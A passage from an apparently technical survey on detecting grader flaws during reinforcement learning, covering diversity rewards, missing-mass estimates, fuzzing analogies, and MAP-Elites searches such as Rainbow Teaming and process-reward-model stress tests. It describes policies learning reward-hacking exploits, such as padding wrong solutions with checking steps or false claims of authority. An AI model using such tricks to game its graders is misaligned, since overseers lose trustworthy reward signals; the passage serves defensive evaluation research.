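Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They trained a red-teaming model to pursue many different goals. Before training, they had the model write a set of reference attacks. During training, each new attack earned extra reward for having an embedding unlike those of the reference attacks. In one setting, the extra reward slightly reduced success on the training goals but increased it on goals the model had never trained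 on. Successful attacks were also more varied than those of the untrained model.

The success on unfamiliar goals is the best evidence here that a diversity reward can uncover additional weaknesses, especially since the detectors that measured it were not used in training. The evidence on variety is weaker, because Padmakumar and colleagues used the same embedding model for the reward and the evaluation, and could not identify any new features when they read the attacks. The reward also compares new attacks only with the old set, not with one another, so a policy could earn it by writing the same unfamiliar attack every time.

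The method was also unreliable. In the setting that had worked best without the diversity term, adding the term made training collapse, and the resulting model rarely succeeded even on its training goals. Each result comes from a single run, so the random seed could account for much of the difference.

### The risk of widening the policy in training

A more diverse policy reveals more of a grader's flaws, but during training the grader also rewards each exploit it accepts. If a diversity method had held the propensities in the first section's example at their early values, family A's exposure alone would have stayed at about 3.1 rewarded exploits per step. At that exposure, Lyu and colleagues' timing formula predicts that exploitation would start around step 90. This estimate is only illustrative, because the propensities are invented and the formula comes from one small policy.

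Some of the remedies favor rare exploits in particular. Asymmetric clipping and REPO both give more reinforcement to unlikely tokens in accepted outputs, whether those outputs are unusual proofs or unusual exploits. Continued variety also lets a policy move from one exploit to another that the grader accepts more often, as happened in three of the low-share runs of Lyu and colleagues.

Greater variety could also protect against exploits. A more varied policy may find honest solutions to hard problems, and once more of its outputs succeed honestly, an exploit gains less from being accepted. Petrenko et al., Jiang et al. and Wu et al. all report better accuracy with their methods, but they did not measure exploits, so we don't know which effect is larger.

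The risk of a wide policy depends largely on whether anyone checks the outputs independently of the grader. Suppose a developer checks 5% of them against a trusted answer. With the early propensities, the developer would find an exploit about every three steps, and so would find the first long before step 90. With the late propensities, the developer would find one about every 140 steps. A wide policy is therefore safer than it first appears if the developer runs such a check and stops training when exploits turn up. Without a check, widening the policy mainly gives it more ways to learn the wrong behavior.

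### Widening a separate test policy

A developer can avoid much of this risk by increasing the diversity of a second policy, used only for testing, instead of the main policy. The test policy writes varied outputs, the grader scores them, and a trusted source decides which are wrong. None of these outputs enters the main policy's training data, so the exploits that the grader accepts are not reinforced in the model the developer plans to release.

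This arrangement measures the two factors of exposure separately. The test policy provides enough wrong outputs in each family to estimate the grader's false-positive rate, while ordinary samples from the main policy provide the propensity. Multiplying the two gives the family's current exposure. A family with a high false-positive rate and almost no propensity is harmless for now, but the developer learns of the flaw before another policy starts producing those outputs.

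The simplest test policy is the main policy at a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. If one token decides between two strategies with probabilities of 99.99% and 0.01%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the rarer one to about 1%. But every other token also becomes more random, so outputs may stop making sense. Chen and colleagues note that such methods often produce only shallow variation and cannot recover approaches the model has never learned. An earlier checkpoint of the main policy may be more useful, since it still has strategies that training later removed.

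A developer could also train the test policy to find exploits, with a reward for variety. The policy might game that reward, as the DQO policy did, but that would waste tests rather than give users a worse model. The more serious danger is that the test policy narrows too. Tava's attackers and those of Bullwinkel and colleagues were used only to find weaknesses, and they still settled on a few approaches. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly, giving the attacker several different sets of instructions, and adding attacks from outside sources. They did not test these ideas, but outside attacks have the advantage of not depending on the attacker's variety.

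A separate policy also makes different mistakes from the main one. A weak test policy could be especially misleading, since a grader may catch most of its wrong answers but miss most of a stronger model's, as in Gupta and Joshi's example. Even when both policies use the same strategy family, the grader may accept the main policy's wording far more often. The developer therefore needs to include the main policy's wrong outputs in the tests, however few there are.

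None of these studies compares a wider training policy with a separate test policy on the same grader, so the case for separating them rests on how GRPO works.

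## Estimating what the grader has not yet faced

Measures of variety describe the outputs in a sample, but a grader may misjudge outputs that the sample does not contain. Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed, and software testers use such estimates to decide when to stop looking for bugs. The estimates apply only to the policy that produced the sample, which is a serious limitation when that policy's outputs may have become less diverse.

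### How much zero exploits can rule out

Suppose a developer checks n independent outputs from one policy and finds no exploits. If the true exploit rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the probability drops below 5% once r exceeds 3/n. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the exploit rate is below 3/n, which is 0.0003 for 10,000 outputs.

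Only outputs that someone has checked against a trusted source count toward n. A run of 300 steps with 256 outputs per step produces 76,800 outputs. If the developer checks 5% of them and finds no exploits, the limit is about 0.0008. This limit applies to the average rate over the run, since the policy was changing throughout. It doubles if the check misses half of all exploits.

The outputs may also not be independent. GRPO samples several outputs for each prompt, and if an exploit works only on certain prompts, the outputs for a given prompt may all succeed or fail together. With eight outputs per prompt, 10,000 outputs cover only 1,250 prompts. A cautious developer would use 1,250 as n, which raises the limit to 0.0024.

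The developer needs wrong outputs from a strategy family to bound the grader's false-positive rate for that family. The table uses the propensities from the first section's example and assumes that the grader rejected every wrong output in a sample of 10,000.

| Family | Wrong outputs, early policy | Limit on false-positive rate | Wrong outputs, late policy | Limit on false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
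| A | 200 | 1.5% | 1 | 95% |
| B | 100 | 3% | 0 | none |
| C | 500 | 0.6% | 100 | 3% |

Both samples would give the same limit of 0.0003 on the exploit rate, but only the early one contains much evidence about families A and B.

### What happens when the policy changes

Extending the limit to another policy requires knowing how far the two policies differ. Suppose the new policy is at most C times likelier than the old one to produce any given output. Its exploit rate is the sum of its probabilities for all the exploits, and none of these is more than C times the old value. So

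new exploit rate ≤ C × old exploit rate ≤ 3C/n

With 10,000 clean outputs, the limit is 0.003 if C is 10 and 0.3 if C is 1,000. Once C passes about 3,300, the limit exceeds 1 and is useless. If the new policy can produce an output that had zero probability under the old one, no finite C is large enough, so there is no limit.

Collapse makes C large because it shrinks the old policy's probabilities. In the example, family A became 200 times rarer during training and family B disappeared. A new model with the early propensities is therefore 200 times as likely as the late policy to use A, and the ratio for B is infinite.

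C can be very large even for similar policies, because small differences in token probabilities multiply over the length of an output. If the new policy is 2% more likely to choose each of 500 tokens, it is about 20,000 times as likely to write the whole output. C also depends on sampling settings. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) sampled from the whole vocabulary during training but from at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position during validation. Training could therefore produce outputs that validation could not, so a clean set of validation outputs would give no limit for the same model's training outputs.

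A more practical version of the bound sets aside the outputs for which the ratio is too high. If a share s of the new policy's outputs are more than C times likelier than before, then

new exploit rate ≤ 3C/n + s

A developer can estimate s, the share of the new policy's behavior on which the old outputs provide little or no evidence, by sampling from the new policy and computing each output's probability under both models. This doesn't require knowing which outputs are correct. In the example, 1,000 outputs from the late policy would contain no exploits 57% of the time, which would give an upper limit of 0.003 on its exploit rate. A new model with the early propensities is five times as likely to use family C, and 3% of its outputs come from families A and B, so s is 0.03. If the wording within each family is unchanged, setting the constant C to 5 gives a limit of 0.015 + 0.03 = 0.045, compared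 with a true exploit rate of 0.0235. Most of that limit comes from s.

### The Good-Turing estimate of missing mass

Missing mass is the probability that the next output belongs to a kind not yet seen in the sample. The usual estimate comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. The formula is very simple:

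missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in n outputs. If 10,000 outputs include five kinds that occur once each, the estimate is 5/10,000, or 0.0005.

If we compare each of the 10,000 outputs with the other 9,999, we find five that are the only one of their kind. Any of those five would have been a new kind had it come last, so about five draws in 10,000 should produce a new kind.

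The estimate needs no assumptions about how many kinds exist or how common they are, but it does need independent outputs from a fixed policy. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, note that its average error in either direction is at most 1/n. They also give an approximate formula for its mean squared error:

(1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

where f₂ is the number of kinds that occur exactly twice. If three kinds occur twice in the example, the typical error, which is the square root of this expression, is about 0.0003. The true missing mass could easily be twice the estimate.

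In small samples, the error can be almost as large as the estimate. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) describes a language model that answered the same question about oil producers 15 times. Its answers fell into six groups by meaning, three of which had only one answer, so the estimate is 3/15, or 0.20. The error formula gives about 0.17, though it is only rough for so few answers. One more answer would change the estimate to 0.25 if it started a new group, and to about 0.13 if it joined one of the three single-answer groups.

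Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the estimate toward 0.5, and more so when rare kinds make up more of the sample. In their example, where they set the missing mass at 0.21, it changes the estimate from 0.20 to 0.204. Across 360 experiments, the corrected estimate was usually about as good as the original or better. But the correction leaves an estimate of zero unchanged, so it would not help a developer whose policy has stopped producing rare kinds.

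### Why a narrow policy looks fully explored

Suppose a policy early in training produces 300 kinds of output in a sample of 10,000, and 40 of those kinds occur only once. The estimated missing mass is 0.004. Later, the same policy produces four kinds, each at least a thousand times, so the estimate is zero.

Ecologists call 1 minus the missing mass the sample coverage. The developer's estimated sample coverage has risen from 99.6% to 100%, even though the grader has now faced four kinds of output instead of 300. Both estimates are reasonable, since the later policy is very unlikely to produce anything new. But sample coverage weights each kind of output by the policy's own probability of producing it, so it should not be confused with the share of possible behaviors the grader has faced, which is what matters for testing a grader.

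A better estimator would not solve this problem. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) uses a genetic algorithm to find estimators with about 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error. It also shows that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on how many kinds are expected to appear once, twice and so on in the sample. The missing mass can therefore be estimated without knowing the full list of kinds, but for the same reason the result contains no information about what another policy would do.

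An earlier use of the method with language models depends on the same condition. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch, that a model cannot work out from other facts. They prove, under certain assumptions, that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training data will invent such facts at a rate close to the share that appear only once in that data. Further training can reduce the rate by moving the model's probabilities away from those frequencies, but the count of single appearances then no longer predicts how often the model will invent facts.

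The developer can avoid this problem by comparing samples from two policies. They can take 10,000 outputs from an earlier checkpoint and count how many belong to the four kinds that the late policy still produces. If 7,000 do, the other 30% are of kinds that the late sample never tested the grader on. This method needs no estimator, but it can't reveal strategies that neither policy uses.

### Residual risk in software fuzzing

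Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes and other errors. A tester who finds no errors after a long search, like a developer who has seen no exploits, still doesn't know whether there are any left to find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal that an ecologist has caught, and each program behavior, such as the path an input takes through the code, as a species.

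If the tester has found no bugs, any bug would be a new species. The probability that the next input reveals a new species is therefore an upper limit on the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input triggers a bug. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants this limit to be one in 100 million. The tester can estimate how many more inputs that would take and decide whether to continue.

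The argument applies to graders only if the definition of a kind includes the grader's verdict. A wrong answer that claims authority and gets rejected must be a different kind from one that gets accepted. Otherwise, a familiar type of answer could produce its first exploit without adding a new kind, and the missing mass would not limit the exploit rate. Even with this definition, the 3/n limit is usually simpler for a sample with no exploits, and it comes with a confidence level. Good-Turing has the advantage of also accounting for new behavior that isn't an exploit.

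Good-Turing can also fail when one input shows several new behaviors at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of an imaginary program with four pieces of code each reached by only one of the first 99 runs. Run 100 enters a long, rarely used branch and raises the number of such pieces to 1,021. Good-Turing divides this by the 100 runs and gives 10.21, which is impossible as a probability. Their method, which builds on work by Ma and Chao, instead counts the runs that reached at least one such piece. Three of the 100 runs did, so the estimate is 0.03. On real programs, the method's median error in estimating the chance of reaching new code was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

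The same correction would also work for outputs that combine several tricks, such as flattery, a false claim of authority and a fake system message. An output with three tricks that appear nowhere else should count once, not three times.

Fuzzing also shows how these estimates can fail when the sampling process learns. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variations of them, so the probability of hitting a particular bug rises over time. Böhme tested the estimators on one such fuzzer, AFL, in campaigns totalling 8.2 months on six programs, and found reasonably low bias. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later studied this type of fuzzer in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and found that estimators designed for a fixed sampling process substantially underestimated the risk. A tester might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to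 reach the level of safety the estimators indicated.

Reinforcement learning can bias the estimate in either direction. Training makes an exploit more likely once the grader accepts it, much as a fuzzer becomes more likely to trigger a bug as its inputs get closer to doing so. An estimate made before the exploit becomes common may therefore be too low. Training also makes the strategies it discards less likely, so an estimate from the whole run may be too high for the current policy. Neither estimate is reliable for a different model.

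### How the choice of kinds changes the answer

Good-Turing requires a rule for when two outputs count as the same kind. If only identical texts count, nearly every long mathematical solution is unique and the missing mass is close to 1, but it may be close to 0 if solutions are grouped by final answer. A policy that keeps rewording one strategy would appear almost unexplored if its outputs are compared by exact text and fully explored if they are grouped by strategy family.

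Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) show the effect on real data in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They collected short prompt fragments that improve a model's performance, such as "no filler words", and plotted the missing mass as the collection grew. They counted two fragments as the same kind if the words they shared made up a large enough fraction of all the distinct words in the pair. With a threshold of one half, nearly every fragment counted as a new kind and the missing mass stayed close to 1. With a threshold of one quarter, the missing mass fell, and the estimated total number of kinds ranged from about 191 on one benchmark to about 550 on another.

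The model that proposed the fragments mattered just as much. For one benchmark, the researchers estimated 337 kinds in total when the small model Qwen3-8B supplied the fragments and 1,061 when a frontier model did. The smaller estimate ranged from 159 to 498 depending on which collection run they left out. A developer who tests a grader with outputs from a weak model could similarly conclude that few strategies remain, when a stronger model would produce many more.

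Spangher and colleagues studied fragments of prompts rather than graded outputs. On four of five benchmarks, the fragments they found only once improved performance more than those they found at least three times. Rare kinds can matter more than common ones, so a small missing mass does not mean that the missing kinds are unimportant.

Developers can also use a similarity rule instead of fixed clusters. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) analyzes an estimate of the probability that the next item will be similar to one that has occurred a given number of times. Any similarity rule is allowed if it is fixed in advance, and the worst-case error shrinks as the sample grows, at the same rate as when items must match exactly. The proof covers items similar to those already seen. The developer still has to choose how similar is similar enough, and a loose rule can still treat two different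 exploits as similar.

### Blind-spot mass

Seeing a kind once is weak evidence about a grader, as family A in the table shows. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea of missing mass to kinds with too few examples. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of all kinds that occur fewer than τ times in the sample:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over every kind x with fewer than τ examples

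With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. For a grader, a sensible threshold might be 60 wrong outputs of each kind, since 60 rejections in a row put the false-positive rate for that kind below 5%.

Pal and colleagues applied the measure to data from wearable motion sensors and to records of 275 hospital admissions. In both, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. They present this agreement as evidence that the problem is general, but the result depends on how finely they divided the data. In one set of sensor recordings, dividing the data by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well as activity increased the number of observed kinds from 14 to 78 and raised the blind-spot mass.

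They also calculated B(τ) from the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to every unseen kind. That method makes B(1) zero for any sample, even if the true missing mass is large. The Good-Turing version is the share of outputs in kinds that occur one to τ times, so it includes kinds that occur exactly τ times, which the observed-frequency calculation leaves out.

The definition's most useful feature for testing a grader is that the example counts and the probabilities P(x) can come from different policies. The counts show how thoroughly the developer has tested each kind, and the probabilities can come from the model whose outputs will be graded next. In the first section's example, only family C has enough wrong outputs among the late policy's 10,000 outputs. Families A and B have a blind-spot mass of 0.0001 under the late policy's probabilities and 0.03 under the early policy's.

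### Novelty scores and new kinds per step

Developers can also track new behavior as it appears. A novelty score, which comes from evolutionary search, compares an output with an archive of earlier ones:

novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

where d₁ to dₖ are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbors in the archive, often measured between embeddings. If the three nearest outputs are at distances of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the score is 0.03. An output whose nearest neighbors are at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 scores 0.7. Once the archive contains several outputs like it, the next one scores much lower. Average embedding distance within a batch lacks this memory, so a policy could keep it high by producing the same varied batch at every step.

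Novelty scores tend to fall even if the policy stays the same, because new outputs are more likely to resemble something in the archive as it grows. A developer can allow for this by building a second archive from a frozen copy of the starting policy and adding outputs to both at the same rate. Irrelevant text can raise the score, as it raised DQO's diversity reward. Counting new strategy families avoids much of this but requires labels.

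The table shows two invented runs in which the grader accepted no wrong outputs. It counts only new kinds of wrong output, because the grader's response to correct outputs is not evidence about its false-positive rate.

| Steps | New kinds in the varied run | New kinds in the narrow run |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 12 | 12 |
| 101–200 | 11 | 2 |
| 201–300 | 10 | 0 |

The exploit counts are identical, but the grader in the varied run kept receiving and rejecting new kinds of wrong output. If later kinds resemble earlier ones, 33 rejections in a row mean the grader would accept the first example of a new kind less than about 9% of the time. The 14 rejections in the narrow run give a limit of about 19%, and the last 100 steps add no further evidence.

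New kinds become rarer over time even when a policy does not narrow. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a guide to statistical reasoning, warns that a slowing discovery curve does not mean the supply has run out. The Good-Turing estimate gives a baseline for how much slowing to expect. If 200 kinds have occurred exactly once in 10,000 outputs, about 2% of the next step's outputs should be of new kinds, or roughly five out of 256. A fixed policy would have less than a 1% chance of producing none, so an abrupt stop suggests that the policy has narrowed. This check works only if the outputs stay in their original order. Spangher and colleagues averaged their curves over 150 random orders because their data came in groups, but shuffling a training log would hide the change the developer wants to detect.

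### The expansion rate of explored entropy space

Zhang and colleagues track new behavior without labels or embeddings. They trained four models on mathematics, rewarding shorter or more predictable answers but not correctness. Most runs improved for a while and then collapsed. Every five steps, the researchers sampled answers to a fixed set of problems. They sorted the tokens into two or three groups by how their entropy changed during training, and described each answer by its average entropy in each group.

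Each answer thus becomes a point on a plane or in three-dimensional space. The explored region is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points so far, and V(t) is its area or volume at step t. Its expansion rate is

R(t) = (V(t) − V(t − 5)) / 5

A low rate means new answers stay within the range of earlier ones. The region never shrinks, so the rate can be low either because the policy has settled on one kind of answer or because it keeps producing the same wide variety.

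In most of these runs, the rate surged as accuracy collapsed. In the others it surged afterward, so Zhang and colleagues treat the surge as a description of collapse, not an early warning. At the peak, a median of 47% of answers lay outside the region explored up to that point. The rate then fell because the degenerate answers soon resembled one another.

The expansion rate measures unfamiliar combinations of token entropy, which can come from a new strategy or from a model that is breaking down. A high rate therefore doesn't show that the grader is being tested in useful new ways. To tell the two causes apart, the developer has to read some of the answers that extended the region and check whether they are serious attempts to satisfy the grader.

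## Quality-diversity search for grader flaws

Estimates of missing mass describe what one policy is likely to produce, so they don't cover strategies that the policy has dropped. A developer can instead list the kinds of output a grader might face and search for an exploit of each kind. Quality-diversity search automates this search by keeping the best example found in each region of a behavior space, whereas an ordinary search keeps only the best overall.

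### How MAP-Elites works

The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a score to maximize and a few descriptors, which are features that candidates should vary in. For a robot, the score might be speed and the descriptors height and weight. For a grader, the score might be the reward that a wrong answer earns and the descriptors its strategy family and length. Dividing each descriptor into categories or intervals produces a grid, and the algorithm fills it as follows:

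1. Generate some random candidates, score them, and place each in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its candidate.
3. Mutate the copy, for instance by asking a language model to rewrite it.
4. Score the mutated copy and work out which cell it belongs in.
5. If that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, put the new candidate there. Otherwise, discard it.
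6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The filled grid is called the archive, and the candidates in it are called elites. Suppose an archive for a judge contains an unsupported explanation that scores 0.90 and a false claim of authority that scores 0.61. A new claim of authority scoring 0.70 replaces the old one, even though the explanation scores higher than both. A lone "{" scoring 0.20 gets its own cell. A search that kept only the best candidate would keep only the explanation.

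MAP-Elites resists the collapse seen in reinforcement learning because candidates in its archive compete only with others in the same cell, and a low-scoring elite is as likely as a high-scoring one to be the parent of the next candidate. In a reinforcement learning policy, all strategies compete for a fixed total probability, so one exploit can drive out another.

A varied archive can also help the search reach difficult cells. In an experiment with small neural networks, Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some elites and found that it often passed through distant parts of the grid. Over 20 runs per method with equal budgets, MAP-Elites filled more cells than random sampling, a single-objective search and an earlier diversity method. It also found the best single network, even though the single-objective search optimized only for that. They described these data as preliminary.

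A cell may be empty because no candidate of that kind exists or because the search failed to find one. The elite in an occupied cell proves that an exploit of that kind exists, but it can't show what share of such outputs the grader accepts, because it is a single example chosen for its high score.

### From novelty search to attacks on language models

MAP-Elites grew out of novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011) presented in *Abandoning Objectives*. Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards only behavior unlike earlier behavior, measured by the kind of novelty score described in the previous section. It can succeed where apparent progress toward the goal is misleading, as with a finger trap, which loosens only when you push your fingers together. In a robot maze, it reached the exit in fewer attempts than a search that rewarded getting closer to the exit. Later algorithms combined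 novelty with competition between similar candidates, and MAP-Elites simplified this with a fixed grid.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to language models in *Rainbow Teaming*. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), this was the first use of quality-diversity search to attack them. The grid has ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack. One model rewrites an existing attack to fit a chosen cell, the target model responds, and a judge decides whether the response is more unsafe than the one the cell's current attack produced. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked against two Llama models. Attacks were less successful when the researchers generated each one from scratch or mutated attacks only within their own cells. LORIA's *Quality Diversity Algorithms* notes that Meta also used the method in developing Llama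 3.

Samvelyan and colleagues had the judge compare pairs of responses partly because a search that maximizes a judge's score may exploit the judge. They measured success with two other classifiers. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes a later search that used one small judge for everything, for consistency. With that design, the judge's mistakes can look like weaknesses in the target. When the grader is the target, the developer wants to find its mistakes, and the search needs a separate, trusted source to decide which answers are wrong.

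*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) kept every attack that scored above a threshold instead of one per cell. Against one model, this produced about 10,400 attacks rather than 100, with similar variety in wording. For testing a grader, many examples per cell would give a better picture of each strategy family, but calculating a false-positive rate would also require counting the rejected attempts.

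These methods search for attacks on a fixed target. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) instead alternate between searching each side of simple games. In a cat-and-mouse game, the algorithm searches for varied cats that can catch a fixed set of mice, then for varied mice that can escape a selection of those cats. Ordinary coverage is misleading here because a chase depends on both animals and can look different when only one of them has changed. They therefore ran tournaments and described each player by which opponents it did well or badly against.

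Selecting opponents by these rankings produced stronger players. On a scale where anything above 0.5 is a win, the cats' best counter to the hardest mouse had a median score of 0.81 with the new selection method and 0.47 with the original one, so there was typically at least one mouse that none of the original cats could beat. However, the new method did not consistently increase diversity.

The same ambiguity could arise in co-training, where a change in the kinds of answers that succeed may come from the policy or from the grader. Unlike cats and mice, whose interests are strictly opposed, a policy and a grader can both do well when the policy writes a correct answer. Lehman and Stanley also warn that two-sided searches often cycle through the same strategies, settle on mediocre players, or stall when one side gets too far ahead. If new exploits stop appearing during co-training, the search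 might have stalled in this way.

### A search for flaws in a process reward model

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, apply MAP-Elites directly to graders. A process reward model scores every step of a solution, and a fixed rule, such as taking the mean or the minimum, combines the step scores into one. The search starts from a correct solution and edits it so that the final answer becomes wrong. The score that it maximizes is the exploit gain:

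gain = max(0, S(edited) − S(original))

where S is the combined score, from 0 to 1. The gain counts only if an independent check confirms that the original answer was right and the edited one is wrong. Any gain above zero is a "strict" exploit, meaning that the grader prefers the wrong solution.

This definition is narrower than the one used so far. If a correct solution scores 0.90 and the wrong version 0.88, the gain is zero, yet training would reward the two almost equally. An archive without exploits therefore does not show that the grader gives wrong answers low scores.

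The grid combines five kinds of edit with five levels of intensity.

| Kind of edit | What the level controls |
|---|---|
| Ends with a confident but unjustified wrong conclusion | Amount of text around the conclusion |
| Adds plausible checking steps around a wrong conclusion | Number of added steps |
| Wraps a wrong result in formal mathematical language | Density of that language |
| Changes the final number to a nearby wrong one | Size of the change |
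| Repeats the wrong answer | Number of repetitions |

For each solution, the search tries one edit of each kind, then 40 mutations that change the kind of edit or move the intensity by one level.

Shihab and Afrin distinguish three kinds of coverage. A cell is visited once the grader has scored a valid candidate from it. It is an exploit cell if its best candidate has a positive gain. It is repaired only if, after retraining, there is a valid upper limit on the gain of every possible attack in it. A new search that finds no exploit is evidence for such a limit but does not prove it. Training the grader on an exploit from the cell is even weaker evidence, because the grader may have learned to reject only that example.

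### Why padding fooled the mean

The researchers mainly targeted Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, testing it on grade-school problems from GSM8K and harder ones from MATH-500. They also tested a model from RLHFlow on GSM8K.

| Grader | Problems | Solutions attacked | Exploits with mean | Exploits with minimum | Largest gain with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | GSM8K | 107 | 44 | 1 | 0.294 |
| Qwen | MATH-500 | 82 | 41 | 19 | 0.232 |
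| RLHFlow | GSM8K | 107 | 645 | 675 | 0.005 |

On GSM8K, the 44 exploits against the mean came from about 17% of the solutions and occupied ten of the 25 cells. Most of the strongest attacks added checking steps. Simple algebra explains why this works. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and an edit adds m steps with an average score of u, the mean changes by

m / (k + m) × (u − r)

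so padding raises the mean whenever the added steps score above the existing average. The minimum cannot rise, because the lowest original score is still there.

Suppose a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for a mean of 0.75. An edit makes the last step wrong, which drops its score to 0.2 and the mean to 0.65. The edit also adds six harmless checking steps that score 0.95 each. These raise the mean by 6/10 × 0.30 = 0.18, to 0.83, so the wrong solution scores 0.08 higher than the correct one. Three added steps would have been enough to put it ahead. Under the minimum rule, the score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 however many of these steps the edit adds.

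The added text does not have to be deceptive. In a control experiment, the researchers changed the final number and either damaged the working, added empty filler, or added a restatement of the goal. All 47 exploits came from adding filler or restating the goal.

The minimum is not a complete defense, because an edit can rewrite the lowest-scoring step instead of adding to it. A smaller trial with 67 GSM8K solutions had found no exploits under the minimum rule, and the larger trial found one. On MATH-500 there were 19 exploits, but the largest gain was only 0.020, so the minimum reduced the severity of exploits more than their number.

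Counts of exploit cells alone can be misleading. The RLHFlow grader had at least one exploit in all 25 cells, but the largest gain from any of them was 0.005. Ranking the two graders by exploit cells would make RLHFlow look much worse, although the Qwen grader's errors were far larger. It helps to count only exploits whose gain is large enough to matter in practice. With a threshold of 0.1, the share of GSM8K solutions with an exploit against the Qwen grader fell from 17% to about 4%.

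### What a share of repaired cells guarantees

If a developer has repaired 96% of the cells, it is tempting to conclude that the worst remaining flaw must be small. Shihab and Afrin prove that this does not follow. Call the largest possible gain in a cell its severity. Let ρ be the share of cells that have been repaired to a severity of at most ε, U the worst severity among the other cells before the repair, and ζ the most that retraining increases the severity of any of those cells. Then

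average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ)

worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and U + ζ

and at most a share 1 − ρ of the cells can have a severity above ε. The share of repaired cells therefore limits the average and the number of bad cells, but it does not appear in the limit on the worst cell.

A simple case proves that no better rule exists. If every cell is equally severe and the developer repairs all but one perfectly, the worst severity stays the same, however many cells the grid has.

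The researchers illustrated this with an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities. They ran MAP-Elites for increasing numbers of evaluations, set the severity of every cell it had reached to 0.017, and recorded the highest severity that remained. The last column shows what the highest severity would be if it fell in proportion to coverage.

| Evaluations | Cells covered | Worst severity left | Proportional guess |
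|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At 96% coverage, the average severity is at most 0.04, but the worst is 0.62. The experiment assumes perfect repair, so it tests the arithmetic but not how well retraining works.

The low average gives little reassurance if a policy later trains against the grader, because it counts every cell equally, even though a policy won't use them all equally often. Shihab and Afrin also give a version of the limit that weights cells by how likely they are in use. If half of a policy's attacks came from the worst cell in the example, the limit on average severity would be 0.32 instead of 0.04. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy's attacks in this way, provided the policy samples the remaining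 exploit often enough to learn it.

### A guarantee based on distance

To limit the worst case, a developer needs to know how far any possible attack could be from one that has already been tested. Shihab and Afrin call the largest such distance the covering radius, r. If the gain can change by at most L for each unit of distance, and every tested attack has a gain of at most ε after the repair, then

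worst gain ≤ ε + L × r

Every untested attack is within distance r of a tested one and can exceed that neighbor's gain by at most L × r. With ε = 0.02 and L = 0.5, a radius of 0.1 limits the gain to 0.07, and a radius of 1 limits it to 0.52.

The researchers tried this formula on the Qwen archive. They counted the distance between two cells as 1 if the kinds of edit differed, plus 0.25 for each level of difference in intensity. The largest rate of change they had observed was 0.46. The limit was 0.48 whether they tested the worst 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells, and it fell to 0.02 only when they tested all 25.

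Twenty cells did no better than five because each set left out at least one kind of edit entirely. The placement of the tests matters more than their number. By the same formula, testing only the middle level of each kind of edit would take five cells and give a radius of 0.5 and a limit of 0.25.

Shihab and Afrin stress that none of these numbers is a guarantee. The theorem requires distances between complete attacks, including the problem and the exact wording, but two attacks in the same cell can be very different. It also requires a true upper limit on the rate of change, and 0.46 is only the largest value the researchers observed. For language-model judges, that rate may be very large, because Lyu and colleagues found that a judge can treat two wordings of the same strategy very differently. In that case, the formula gives a useful limit only when the tested attacks are extremely close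 together.

### Simpler searches did as well

MAP-Elites did not outperform simpler methods on this grid. Each method had 45 evaluations per solution. The table gives the share of the 25 cells in which each method found an exploit. The second comparison used about half of the solutions.

| Search method | All solutions | Half of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every cell | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Random edits | 0.48 | 0.40 |
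| MAP-Elites | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Single-objective search | 0.12 | 0.18 |

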